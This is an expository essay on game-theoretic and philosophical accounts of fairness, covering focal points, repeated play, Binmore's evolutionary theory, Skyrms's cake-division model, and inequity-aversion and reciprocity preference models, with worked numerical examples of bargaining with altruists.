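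A defender of principles can answer that a fairness rule can have authority without agreement, just as a treatment can work even when people disagree about it. But doctors who disagree about a treatment can check whether patients recover. Emma and Felix have no comparable test for their rules, unless there are facts about fairness that they can discover some other way.

### Focal points

People reach agreements every day without solving any of these problems. Thomas Schelling offered an explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two of them had not arranged a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth was no better than many other places, but people expected others to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*, an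 option that people can coordinate on because it stands out.

Haggling over a price has a similar structure. Suppose a seller would accept anything above 200 dollars and a buyer would pay up to 300. Each would rather give way than lose the sale, so each tries to guess where the other will stop. They may both stop at 250 because it is the obvious place, just as two armies may stop at a river.

Which split seems obvious depends on how people usually describe the situation. When two families share the cost of a holiday house, an equal split could mean equal amounts per family, per person or per night. A community that always counts by family will find the per-family split obvious, and someone who proposes another may seem to be trying to take unfair advantage.

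### Repeated play

A focal point helps people find an agreement, but they also need a reason to keep it. In small communities, the reason is often that they will meet again. Binmore uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players, Adam and Eve, get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. When they play once, both cheat. When they expect to keep playing, each can cooperate until the other cheats and then cheat forever. Someone who cheats against this strategy gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if the chance of another round is always at least a half.

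Other arrangements are equilibria too. Suppose Eve cooperates in every round and Adam cheats in every third one. Adam then averages 2.33 and Eve 1.33. Eve will accept this if she cares enough about the future and would get only 1 per round once cooperation broke down. More generally, according to the *folk theorem*, patient players who can observe each other can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than the others could hold them down to.

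In Antwerp, diamond traders pass stones to each other for inspection without contracts, and they exclude any trader they suspect of cheating. Among friends and colleagues, the penalty may be only a gruffer greeting. Binmore counts the law as part of the same system because police officers and judges also have to find it worthwhile to do their jobs.

So repetition can explain why people keep an agreement, but it explains fair and unfair agreements equally well. A group that can sustain thousands of different agreements still needs some way to choose one.

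### Binmore's game of life and game of morals

Binmore thinks that fairness evolved for this purpose. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* describes the two games on which the theory rests. The *game of life* is the situation that people actually face, repeatedly, and its only rules are those nobody can break, such as the laws of physics and the limits of technology. In the *game of morals*, people act as if anyone could call for a new agreement behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows who they will turn out to be. Rawls invented this device, called the *original position*, to work out the principles of a just society. In Binmore's theory, people use it without noticing to decide, for example, who goes through a door first or who washes the dishes. The imagined agreement selects an equilibrium of the game of life, and people then keep to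 it out of self-interest.

Binmore traces the device to food sharing. A vampire bat that goes several nights without blood will probably die, and bats share with roostmates who have shared with them before. Early human foragers could insure one another in the same way. Two hunters who agree how to share on days when only one succeeds don't know which of them that will be. Each has to imagine being the unlucky one, and imagining being the other person takes only one more step. Binmore suggests that people first took this step within the family, where they had already evolved to care about one another, and later extended it to strangers by treating them as honorary relatives.

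He illustrates the possible results with the Meeting Game, in which Adam and Eve choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the ten places matter here.

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Why it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 | Equal gains |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 | Largest product of gains (Nash) |
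| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 | Largest sum |

Binmore thinks that people behind the veil would agree to maximise a sum of utilities, as Harsanyi argued, if an outside power enforced the agreement. But foragers had no outside enforcer. Anyone who came out badly could demand another round of bargaining, so only terms that gave nobody a reason to do so would last. Binmore argues that these terms are egalitarian.

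However, Adam and Eve need a way to compare their gains before they can equalise them. Binmore proposes that each culture assigns each person a number, called a *social index*, and that people consider an outcome fair when their gains are in proportion to these numbers. If Adam's index is 3 and Eve's is 2, the fair meeting place is 7, because their gains there are 30 and 20.

Nash's rule also picks that place. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, argues that social evolution adjusts the indices until the egalitarian outcome coincides with the Nash solution. Adam and Eve would then sincerely call place 7 fair, although two hard bargainers with no interest in fairness would also have agreed on it. In this theory, fairness is a quick way to reach the result of a negotiation, and in the long run that result depends on power.

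Binmore's main evidence is that foraging societies from Greenland to the Kalahari share food, especially meat, on roughly equal terms and without bosses. In some groups, a person may grab food from someone they think has too much, and the owner can't resist if the others agree with the grabber. These similarities could come from a shared instinct, but they could also come from similar economies. Ślepowroński points out that nearly all of Binmore's examples are societies whose food lasts only a few days, so nobody could accumulate much.

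Robert Sugden, another economist, accepted that fairness norms evolve but saw no need for the original position, the imagined bargain behind a veil of ignorance. In his comment on Binmore's lecture, he described two drivers meeting at a crossroads. One gives way to the driver who got there first because he has learned that other drivers do so. This rule probably spread because it is simple and works in many situations, and once people rely on it, they resent anyone who breaks it.

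Sugden's explanation is clearly better for the crossroads. Binmore needs cases where a simple custom would not be enough, and he predicts that fairness norms in all well-established societies respond in the same way to need, effort, ability and status. For status, he expects people everywhere to think it fair that a high-ranking person gets the smaller share. This is hard to reconcile with an example from his earlier paper, in which a poor relative at a nineteenth-century dinner table would have been in trouble for taking too much of his favourite dish.

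### How a population comes to divide a cake

Sugden's kind of explanation requires only that people copy what works, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms built a model of this. Two people each demand a share of a cake without consulting each other. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. Each person in a large population always makes the same demand, either a third, a half or two thirds, and people meet at random. We can call those who demand a third modest and those who demand two thirds greedy.

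A proportion *m* of players are modest and demand a third, *h* demand half, and *g* are greedy and demand two thirds. A modest player always gets 1/3. Someone who demands half gets it unless she meets a greedy player, so she averages (*m* + *h*)/2. A greedy player gets two thirds from a modest player and nothing from anyone else, so she averages 2*m*/3. After each round, every group grows or shrinks in proportion to its average payoff. This process could be genetic, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that a similar one results when people compare their payoff with that of someone chosen at random and tend to copy whoever did better.

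Suppose the three groups start out equal. The modest players and those who demand half both average 0.333, while the greedy players average 0.222. In the next round, the first two groups each make up 37.5 per cent of the population and the greedy 25 per cent. With fewer greedy players, demanding half now earns 0.375, more than either alternative, and that strategy eventually takes over the population.

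If the population instead starts with 50 per cent modest players, 10 per cent who demand half and 40 per cent greedy players, demanding half earns only 0.30, while the other two strategies earn 0.333. The people who demand half slowly disappear, and the population settles at half modest and half greedy. Two greedy players who meet get nothing, and two modest players leave a third of the cake unclaimed, so people average a third of a cake each instead of the half they would get if everyone demanded half. The population stays at this mix because nobody can do better by changing strategy.

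Skyrms found that the unequal ending almost vanishes if people are somewhat more likely to meet others who use the same strategy. Suppose each player meets someone with the same strategy in one encounter out of five, and a random person in the other four. Greedy players then meet each other more often, so a population without equal dividers settles at 62.5 per cent modest and 37.5 per cent greedy. A few newcomers who demand half would earn 0.35, compared with 0.333 for everyone else, so the newcomers' strategy spreads.

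D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why greedy players would seek each other out. Players who demand half have a reason to meet because they do well together, but two greedy players get nothing, and modest players do equally well with anyone. When only those who demanded half sought their own kind, some starting points again led to the unequal ending. This happens because a population without equal dividers goes back to half modest and half greedy, where newcomers who demand half earn 0.30 instead of 0.35. When the greedy also avoided each other, the range of starting points that led to the unequal ending grew by about two thirds.

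The model gives equal division a good chance of becoming the standard but does not guarantee it. This fits the convention view, which predicts that populations with different histories can end up with different standards. But the model only weakly supports any claim about how our own standards arose. D'Arms and colleagues note that real divisions seldom involve a referee who takes the cake away when the demands are too high. They also doubt that a habit of demanding half amounts to a concept of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evolutionary models have not fulfilled economists' hope that they would show which equilibrium a group will choose.

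### Does the explanation leave anything to justify?

Binmore argues from his theory that if our ancestors had come to share in some other way, the resulting norms would seem just as solid to us as our present ones. He admits that his own hopes for society have no source of moral authority, and he thinks the same is true of everyone else's.

Explaining why people believe something doesn't usually show that it is false. A man may have learned his multiplication tables because he was afraid of his teacher, but seven times eight is still 56. An explanation is more damaging if it implies that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Binmore's argument is of this kind, because a norm can solve a coordination problem without being true. But to reach his conclusion from the game theory, he also has to assume that we have no other way of finding out what is fair.

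A *moral realist* rejects that assumption, holding that there are facts about fairness which don't depend on anyone's attitudes or customs. In the cake model, both endings are stable, yet it makes sense to ask which is fairer, and no further detail about the dynamics would answer the question. People also condemn arrangements that are equilibria. Binmore thinks it would have been pointless to urge the abolition of slavery in classical times. A realist can agree and add that slavery was unjust even then. On this view, evolution gave us a rough sense of fairness, which we have improved by reasoning, much as we improved a rough sense of number.

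The realist's case is weak where it compares our sense of fairness with other kinds of knowledge. Good eyesight helped our ancestors because the lions they saw were really there, but a sense of fairness would have helped them as long as their neighbours shared it, whatever the moral facts were. If that sense was badly wrong to begin with, reasoning from it may not have brought us much closer to the truth.

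*Contractualists* don't need facts of this kind. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that allow an action. On this view, the origin of a rule is irrelevant if everyone who lives under it has good enough reason to accept it. Driving on the left passes this test although it is arbitrary. The arrangement in which Adam cheats in every third round does not obviously pass. Eve can object that she contributes more and gets less, when equal cooperation would be just as stable. Adam can't answer her objection by citing the folk theorem, which only explains why she goes along with the arrangement.

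Binmore could reply that people judge which objections are reasonable by the standards they grew up with. This is partly true. Emma and Felix each have a reasonable complaint about the other's favourite rule, and contractualism doesn't clearly determine whose complaint is stronger. It may rule out an agreement that rests on arson and still permit several rules for dividing an honest gain. If the people around Emma and Felix have long used one of the permitted rules and made their plans around it, the two of them have a good reason to use it too.

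## The view that fairness is part of what players want

A convention can explain why people expect an even split, but it is less clear why they would give up money when a stranger offers less. Suppose Leo has 100 dollars to divide in an ultimatum game and offers Mona 20. Nobody else will learn what she does, and the two will never meet again. She refuses, so both get nothing. According to a third view of fairness, Mona refused because she preferred that outcome to taking 20 dollars while Leo kept 80.

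Economists have written many formulas for preferences of this kind. The formulas differ in what Mona cares about, and so in which offers she will refuse. Below, *s* is the share of the money that Leo offers her, and he keeps 1 − *s*.

### Altruism and spite

The simplest formula uses only Mona's altruism weight, *w*. Accepting is worth *s* + *w*(1 − *s*) to her, and refusing is worth 0. If *w* is one half, she values a one-dollar offer at 50.5, because Leo's 99 dollars count half as much to her as her own. She would even pay 90 dollars for a deal that gave Leo 190.

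Bushong (2024) explains in *Altruism, Fairness, and Social Preferences* that refusing an offer takes money from both players, so self-interest and concern for the other player both favour accepting. An altruist therefore never refuses. Altruism lowers the smallest offer a person will accept, so we need envy, spite or a wish to retaliate to explain refusals.

A spiteful person has a negative weight. If Mona's *w* is −0.25, an offer of 20 dollars is worth 20 − 0.25 × 80 = 0 to her, so she refuses anything less. In general, someone with a weight of −*b* refuses shares below *b*/(1 + *b*). But the formula fits the dictator game badly. It implies that a dictator whose weight is below 1 keeps everything and one whose weight is above 1 gives everything away, but many real dictators give half.

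### Inequity aversion

The best-known formula allows the same person to be generous in one game and vindictive in another. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), assume that people dislike having less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, having more. If *x* is a player's own money and *y* is the other player's, her utility is

*U* = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

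At most one of the last two terms applies at a time. α measures how much she minds each dollar by which she is behind, and β measures how much she minds each dollar by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α and lies between 0 and 1. They keep β below 1 because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce her lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α.

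If Leo offers less than half, accepting leaves Mona behind by 1 − 2*s*, so it is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) to her. This is negative, and she refuses, when *s* is below

α/(1 + 2α).

If he offers half or more, accepting is worth *s* − β(2*s* − 1), which is positive for any β below 1, so she accepts.

| Mona's α | Smallest share she accepts | Loss to Leo that makes it worth giving up 1 dollar | Equivalent altruism weight when behind |
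|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none is large enough | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 3 dollars | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 dollars | −1/2 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 1.25 dollars | −0.8 |

While Mona has less than the other player, she chooses exactly as a spiteful person with the weight in the last column would. We therefore can't tell from an ultimatum game whether she is spiteful or inequity-averse. To find out, we would have to give her more than the other player. A person with a constant weight of −1/2 would pay up to 50 cents to make someone poorer than herself lose a dollar. An inequity-averse person would pay nothing for this and might even give the poorer person money.

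### What dictators give and proposers offer

If Leo is a dictator, each dollar he gives Mona costs him one dollar and reduces his lead by two. This is worth it to him if 2β is greater than 1, so he gives half if his β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Many real dictators give something in between, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge. They suggest that people mind each extra dollar of advantage more when the gap is already large, so a dictator might reduce a large gap but leave a small one.

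In an ultimatum game, Leo also has to consider whether Mona will refuse. If he knows her α and his β is below 0.5, he offers the smallest share she will accept. If he doesn't know her α, he has to weigh a larger share for himself against the risk of getting nothing. Fehr and Schmidt work this out for a population in which 30 per cent of responders have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. They chose these numbers to fit the results of ultimatum experiments. The table gives the average utility three proposers can expect from dividing 100 dollars.

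| Offer | Chance that she accepts | Proposer with β = 0 | Proposer with β = 0.25 | Proposer with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 30% | 30 | 22.5 | 12 |
| 25 | 60% | 45 | 37.5 | 27 |
| 33.33 | 90% | **60** | 52.5 | 42 |
| 44.44 | 100% | 55.6 | **52.8** | 48.9 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | **50** |

A completely selfish proposer offers a third of the money. A proposer with a β of 0.25 offers 44 dollars, although he would give nothing as a dictator. Only the proposer with a β of 0.6 would give as much if Mona could not refuse. A generous offer in an ultimatum game may therefore come mostly from fear of refusal.

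### Relative shares and the worst off

*ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton 2000) develops a similar theory in which people care about their own money and their share of the total. For any given amount of money, a player likes it best when her share equals the average. The theory allows many formulas for a player's utility. One measures money as a fraction of the 100 dollars and subtracts four times the square of the difference between her share and one half from her own money. If both players get nothing, the theory treats their shares as equal, so refusing gives a utility of 0. Mona then refuses offers below 25 dollars, because at 25 her utility is 0.25 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.

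As a dictator, the same Mona would keep 62.50 and give 37.50, so this theory can explain gifts between nothing and half, but it has trouble explaining gifts of exactly half. Close to an even split, taking slightly more gets her more money and barely reduces fairness, so she always keeps a little extra.

The two theories also differ about what a refusal achieves. Suppose a refusal leaves each player with a tenth of what the offer would have given them, instead of nothing. Mona's share of the total is the same whether she accepts or refuses, so under Ockenfels and Bolton's theory she accepts any offer. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, refusing shrinks the gap between the players as well as the money, and she refuses the same offers as before.

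With three players, the theories differ on whom people compare themselves with. Suppose A has 100 dollars and gives none of it to B, who has nothing. C has 50 dollars and can pay to punish A, who loses three dollars for each dollar C spends. Under Ockenfels and Bolton's theory, C has no reason to punish, because C already has a third of the total. Fehr and Schmidt instead compare C with A and B separately and average the two comparisons. Each dollar spent brings C two dollars closer to A and one dollar closer to B, so C punishes if α + β/2 is greater than 1. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, a later survey by Fehr and Schmidt (2006), reports that about 60 per cent of the people in C's position punished A in an experiment of this kind.

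Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002 that people want to help the worst off and to increase the total, rather than to reduce differences. Their basic formula is

*U* = (1 − γ)*x* + γ[δ · min(*x*, *y*) + (1 − δ)(*x* + *y*)].

Here γ is the weight a player puts on the good of the group, and δ is how much of that weight goes to the worst off. If Mona has less than Leo, this simplifies to *x* + γ(1 − δ)*y*. Leo's money never makes an outcome worse for her, so she accepts every offer. As a dictator she gives half if γ(1 + δ) is greater than 1 and nothing if it is less.

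Charness and Rabin therefore had to extend their model to explain refusals. In their full model, people care less about someone who has behaved badly. But if Mona simply stops caring about Leo, she is selfish towards him and still takes any positive amount. She refuses only if the model also includes a wish to harm him. If *f* is the strength of this wish and she thinks he deserves no consideration, her utility becomes *x* − γ*f* · *y*. With γ = 0.5 and *f* = 1, she refuses anything below a third, just as she would with a spite weight of −1/2.

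### Why intentions require beliefs

Mona may judge the same 90/10 split differently depending on whether Leo could have offered half. A formula that contains only the final amounts can't represent this difference. In *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, Rabin (1993) started instead from the observation that people will give up money to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind.

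He defines Leo's kindness by comparing what Leo gives Mona with what he could have given her. The standard is the midpoint between the most and the least she could get from his choices, leaving out any choice that is worse for both of them. His kindness is the difference between what she gets and this midpoint, divided by the whole range of what he could have given her. Mona's kindness to Leo has the same definition, and her utility is

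money + (Leo's kindness) × (1 + Mona's kindness).

In Weibull's small ultimatum game, Leo chooses between an even split and a 90/10 split that Mona can refuse. If he expects her to accept, he can give her 50 or 10 dollars. The midpoint is 30, so the kindness of the 90/10 offer is (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5. If Mona accepts, her kindness is 0, because refusing would be worse for both. If she refuses, he loses all 90 dollars, and her kindness is −1. Accepting is therefore worth the value of ten dollars minus 0.5, and refusing is worth 0. If ten dollars are worth 0.3 to her on this scale, she refuses. If Leo had no even split to offer, his kindness would be 0, and she would accept the ten dollars.

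Her reply can also depend on what she believes Leo expected. If he thought she would refuse the 90/10 split, then he chose to leave them both with nothing when each could have had 50, and his kindness is −1. Suppose ten dollars are worth 0.7 to her. She accepts if she believes he expected her to accept (0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2) and refuses if she believes he expected her to refuse (0.7 − 1 = −0.3), although the offer and the alternatives are the same in both cases.

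Rabin argues that changing the payoffs attached to outcomes cannot represent a concern for fairness. Two people want to spend an evening together, but he prefers opera and she prefers boxing. If she goes to boxing because she expects him there, he is glad to join her. If she goes to boxing although she expects him at the opera, he thinks she is being spiteful and may go to the opera to spite her in return. She goes to boxing in both cases, but he strictly prefers boxing in the first and opera in the second. If his utility depended only on where they both went, he could not have both preferences.

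In *Tit for Tat*, Segal and Sobel (1999) reach part of this result with simpler tools. They show that, under a few conditions, a player chooses as if he were maximizing his own selfish utility plus some multiple of the other player's, and that this multiple depends on the other player's strategy. Mona's weight on Leo's money could then be positive when he offers half and negative when he offers ten. But their approach doesn't cover the opera example, because her strategy is the same in both cases.

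Rabin's model has some awkward features. Kindness always lies between −1 and 1/2, whatever the stakes, so money matters more as the amounts grow. This seems broadly right, and Rabin expects most people to refuse 10 cents out of a dollar but accept 1 million dollars out of 10 million. However, the model doesn't fix how much money one unit of kindness is worth, and its predictions change if we count in cents instead of dollars. It also often has several equilibria. If ten dollars are worth only 0.1, then in one equilibrium Leo makes the 90/10 offer even though both know Mona will refuse it, because each believes the other is hostile.

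### Offers as evidence of character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, found a way to include some of this without departing from ordinary game theory. In his model Mona cares about what kind of person Leo is, rather than why he made a particular choice. Everyone has an altruism coefficient between −1 and 1. If Mona's is *a*ₘ and Leo's is *a*ₗ, her weight on his money is

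(*a*ₘ + λ*a*ₗ)/(1 + λ),

where λ measures how much her attitude depends on his. Suppose her own coefficient is 0 and λ is 0.5. If she thinks Leo's coefficient is −0.75, her weight is −0.25 and she refuses anything under 20 dollars. If she thinks it is 0, she takes whatever he offers. She can't observe his coefficient, so she has to infer it from his offer, and a low offer suggests spite.

Levine first tried the model with λ set to 0. He inferred how much spite there was among responders from their refusals in an ultimatum experiment. Because proposers came from the same population, he could then calculate what they should have demanded, and it was considerably more than they did. A positive λ fits better, partly because the people who accept a greedy demand tend to be altruists, and a kind proposer would rather not exploit them. But the model can't explain gifts in the dictator game, because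 nobody in it values another person's dollar as much as their own.

In Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (2006), people become angry with anyone who seems to fall short of a minimum level of altruism. In an earlier version that Fehr and Schmidt describe in their survey, this anger makes Mona's weight on the other player's payoff drop suddenly to −1, so she refuses any offer below half. This would explain how a slightly lower offer can turn goodwill into hostility.

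### Sympathy and commitment

All these formulas treat fairness, or anger at unfairness, as one more thing that people want. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, thought this description of people leaves something out. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he distinguished *sympathy* from *commitment*. You act from sympathy if you help someone because knowing that they are suffering makes you feel worse. You act from commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think the suffering is wrong and are ready to do something about it. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for herself.

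Sen illustrated this with a story about two boys and two apples, which Bushong tells in a version by the economist Robert Frank. A boy finds a large apple and a small one, keeps the large one and gives his friend the other. The friend complains that this was unfair, because he would have kept the small one. The first boy replies that the apples are then divided as the friend wanted. Sen commented that the friend lost nothing if he would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. The friend's annoyance suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he ought to.

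Mona may refuse 20 dollars because Leo's 80 dollars would annoy her so much that she is better off with nothing. Or she may know she would be happier with the 20 dollars, but think that people shouldn't go along with such offers. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives her an α above 1/3 in both cases. The difference would matter to a friend who could accept on her behalf, because accepting would make her worse off in the first case and better off in the second.

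An economist can answer that utility, in the modern sense, only represents choices, so it covers commitments as well. This is correct, but it means that an outcome with higher utility for a person may not be better for her, and an agreement that raises everyone's utility may not benefit everyone. Estimates of α and β also only represent choices, so they are poor evidence about feelings. Researchers can calculate them for any source of choices, as Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) did for a small language model in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*.

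### Whether the formulas explain anything

Economists long avoided explaining puzzling behaviour by changing the preferences they assumed people had. With enough freedom to choose those preferences, they could account for anything a person did, and so would have explained nothing. If Mona refused 20 dollars one day and accepted 20 dollars the next, they could attribute the refusal to a dislike of inequality and the acceptance to a generous mood. Fehr and Schmidt report the common warning that this approach would open Pandora's box.

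They reply that experiments can now test claims about preferences. Suppose Mona refuses 30 dollars out of 100 but accepts 35. Under the inequity-aversion formula, her α is then between 0.75 and about 1.17, which lets us predict her choices in other games. For example, if she gets 400 either way, she should prefer that a stranger get 400 rather than 750, as should anyone with an α above 0. When Charness and Rabin offered this choice to 26 people, about 70 per cent gave the stranger 750. The formula was apparently wrong about many of them, which would be impossible if it fitted every possible choice.

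This view has also had successes. Fehr and Schmidt took their population of responders from ultimatum games and applied it to a game in which several responders compete for one offer. If someone else is going to accept a low offer, a responder can't prevent inequality by refusing, so she may as well accept. With five responders, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one has an α of 0 and will accept anything, in which case the proposer can keep everything. In the last round of one such experiment, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero.

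Selfish players would behave the same way, so this mainly shows that the formula is compatible with hard bargaining in markets. A better test comes from games in which four people can contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish those who didn't. If everyone were selfish, nobody would pay to punish, so nobody would contribute. Assuming the same population as before, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61 per cent of groups could sustain full cooperation. In the experiment, about 80 per cent of people contributed everything they could.

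The reply works best for formulas with few parameters. Charness and Rabin's full model has so many parameters that Fehr and Schmidt think it would be very difficult to test, and models with many equilibria can fit opposite results. Simpler formulas make clearer predictions, but more of those predictions turn out to be wrong. Even a formula that predicted well might not describe how people decide. In *Perfect or Bounded Rationality* (2004), Güth and Kliemt argue that theories of perfectly rational choice can't truly explain behaviour in such games, whatever preferences they assume.

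### Where the standard of equality comes from

Inequity aversion describes how much Mona minds getting less than a fair share, but it doesn't specify which share is fair. In the laboratory, the players are strangers who got their roles by chance, so researchers can reasonably assume that an equal split of the money is fair. Outside the laboratory, people have to choose what to compare and with whom. Fehr and Schmidt cite evidence that workers in firms without a union compare their pay only with their colleagues' pay, while teachers' unions look at wages in other school districts.

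Two groups could therefore have the same α and β and still refuse different offers, just as the two families with the holiday house could disagree about what an equal split is. We can use the formula to calculate how much either family would give up to avoid an unfair bill, but only after someone has used a principle or a convention to decide what an equal split is.

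## What happens when altruistic preferences enter a bargaining rule

Rules such as Nash's divide things according to people's utilities, and an altruist's utility already includes concern for the other person. If both utilities go into the rule, the other person's gains count twice, once through his own utility and once through the altruist's.

### An altruist bargains with an egoist

Nora and Paul have a sum of 1 to divide, and each gets nothing if they can't agree. Paul cares only about his own money. Nora has an altruism weight of 0.2, so a dollar for Paul is worth 20 cents to her. If she receives *x* and he receives 1 − *x*, her utility is *x* + 0.2(1 − *x*), or 0.2 + 0.8*x*, and his is 1 − *x*.

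Nash's rule maximises the product (0.2 + 0.8*x*)(1 − *x*). Its slope is 0.6 − 1.6*x*, which is zero when *x* is 0.375. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of their best possible utility, which is 1 for each, so 0.2 + 0.8*x* equals 1 − *x*, and *x* is 0.444. The sum of their utilities is 1.2 − 0.2*x*, which is largest when Nora gets nothing.

| Rule | Nora's money | Paul's money | Nora's utility | Paul's utility |
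|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, with altruism removed first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Removing altruism doesn't rescue the utilitarian rule, because every division then adds up to 1 and the rule can't choose between them.

The double counting is clearest when the two players' utilities are added together. A dollar for Nora adds 1 to the total, while a dollar for Paul adds 1 through his utility and 0.2 through hers. Under Nash's rule, Nora loses out because she would be 0.2 better off than with no deal even if Paul took everything, and the rule counts that 0.2 as a gain she already has.

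As a dictator, Nora would keep all the money, like anyone with an altruism weight below 1. She also prefers the even split to Nash's division. So the missing eighth is not a gift from her to Paul. Nash's rule gives her less because she cares about him, even though caring about him would never lead her to give that money away.

The same thing happens if Nora and Paul take turns making offers and every refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that the talks collapse. Nora then proposes to keep 0.408, and Paul proposes that she get 0.342. If both were selfish, those shares would be 0.526 and 0.474. *Bargaining Game with Altruistic and Spiteful Preferences*, which analyses a richer model of alternating offers, also finds that a player's share falls with his own altruism and rises with the other player's. So 0.375 may be a good prediction of what Nora would get from someone who knew her well, but that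 doesn't make it fair.

### The general formula

If Nora's altruism weight is *a* and Paul's is *b*, Nash's rule gives Nora

*x* = 1/(2(1 − *b*)) − *a*/(2(1 − *a*)).

In *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, Bolle and Otto use the same kind of altruism and start from the least that each player would accept. Nora would accept a share as low as −0.25, paying 0.25 of her own money so that Paul could have 1.25. Paul would accept any deal that leaves Nora no more than 1. Nash's rule puts her share halfway between −0.25 and 1, at 0.375.

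The formula applies only when both weights are below 1 and the result lies between 0 and 1. If Paul is selfish, Nora gets nothing once her weight reaches one half, even though she then values his money only half as much as her own. If both have the same weight, they divide the money evenly. The formula also covers people who care about each other's satisfaction rather than each other's money. Nora's satisfaction then depends on Paul's, which in turn depends on hers, but this only multiplies all her utilities by 1/(1 − *ab*), and such changes of scale don't affect the division under Nash's rule.

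It also assumes that money is equally valuable at every level and that both get nothing if the talks fail. Suppose Paul would instead get 0.3 without a deal. A selfish Nora would get 0.35, but if she puts a weight of 0.2 on his payoff, she gets 0.2625. Her altruism costs her less than when he would get nothing, because she has less reason to worry about how he would fare without a deal.

Altruism can work differently if people care more about someone the less that person has. A wife might then want to keep 80 dollars out of 100 and give her selfish husband 20. Both prefer this to a 90–10 split, so no sensible rule would give her 90. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, shows that altruism of this kind removes the most lopsided agreements and adds no new ones, whichever bargaining rule a couple uses. He thinks such altruism in husbands helps explain why wives in nineteenth-century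 England and America often did better than a theory of selfish spouses would predict, even though they had few rights over property or children and little chance of divorce.

### The partner who doesn't mind where they eat

Ada and Ben's choice of restaurant raises the same problem. If only their tastes in food count, Nash's rule gives the Thai restaurant, Ada's favourite, a probability of 0.38 and the pizzeria 0.62. If Ben gives Ada's scores as much weight as his own, the Thai restaurant is worth 0.65 to him and the pizzeria 0.7. He still slightly prefers the pizzeria, but Nash's rule now picks the Thai restaurant with certainty. If he gives her scores three times the weight of his own, he prefers the Thai restaurant too, so they no longer need to bargain.

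Suppose they eat Thai food every week. If Ben would choose the Thai restaurant even when the decision was entirely his, he seems to have no grounds for complaint. He has been generous, and a friend who insisted on pizza for his sake would not be helping him. But if he would have chosen pizza, the rule has ignored his own tastes because he was considerate towards Ada.

Ben may instead be giving way on restaurants because Ada gives way on something else. Say choosing the restaurant is worth 10 to Ada and 2 to Ben, while choosing the holiday is worth 2 to her and 10 to him. If they toss a coin for each decision, each expects 6, but each gets 10 if she always chooses the restaurant and he always chooses the holiday. A friend who saw only the restaurant decisions would think Ben was being pushed around or was unusually kind, when he had made a good trade.

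Money can serve the same purpose as the holiday. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* discusses two people dividing tokens that one can exchange for far more money than the other can. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give each of them half the tokens, because neither rule depends on how much more the tokens are worth to one of them. If payments are possible, the person who gets more money per token can take all the tokens and share the proceeds, which leaves both better off.

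Ben may also defer because he has learned that his wishes don't matter. A woman raised to think only of her family's good, for example, may sincerely want her husband and sons to eat first and go to school longest. In a bargaining model she looks like a strong altruist, so the rule gives her less. She then has less education and fewer ways of earning a living, which weakens her position in the family's next decision. Her satisfaction with the result is poor evidence that it is fair, because the same unequal treatment produced it.

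In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi suggests relying on *informed* preferences, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. He also excludes preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. Using informed preferences would help if the woman wrongly believed that girls learn nothing at school, but it may not if she knows the facts and still puts herself last. We would learn more from what she wanted after some years with her own income and a real chance to refuse.

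### Removing concern for others

One response is to remove preferences about other people before applying the rule. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, traces the philosophical debate about this, which mostly concerns public policy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from *external* preferences, about what others should have. A white law school applicant might favour racial segregation because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he despises black people, an external one. Dworkin also counted the preference as external if the applicant wished everyone well but took more pleasure in the success of other white people.

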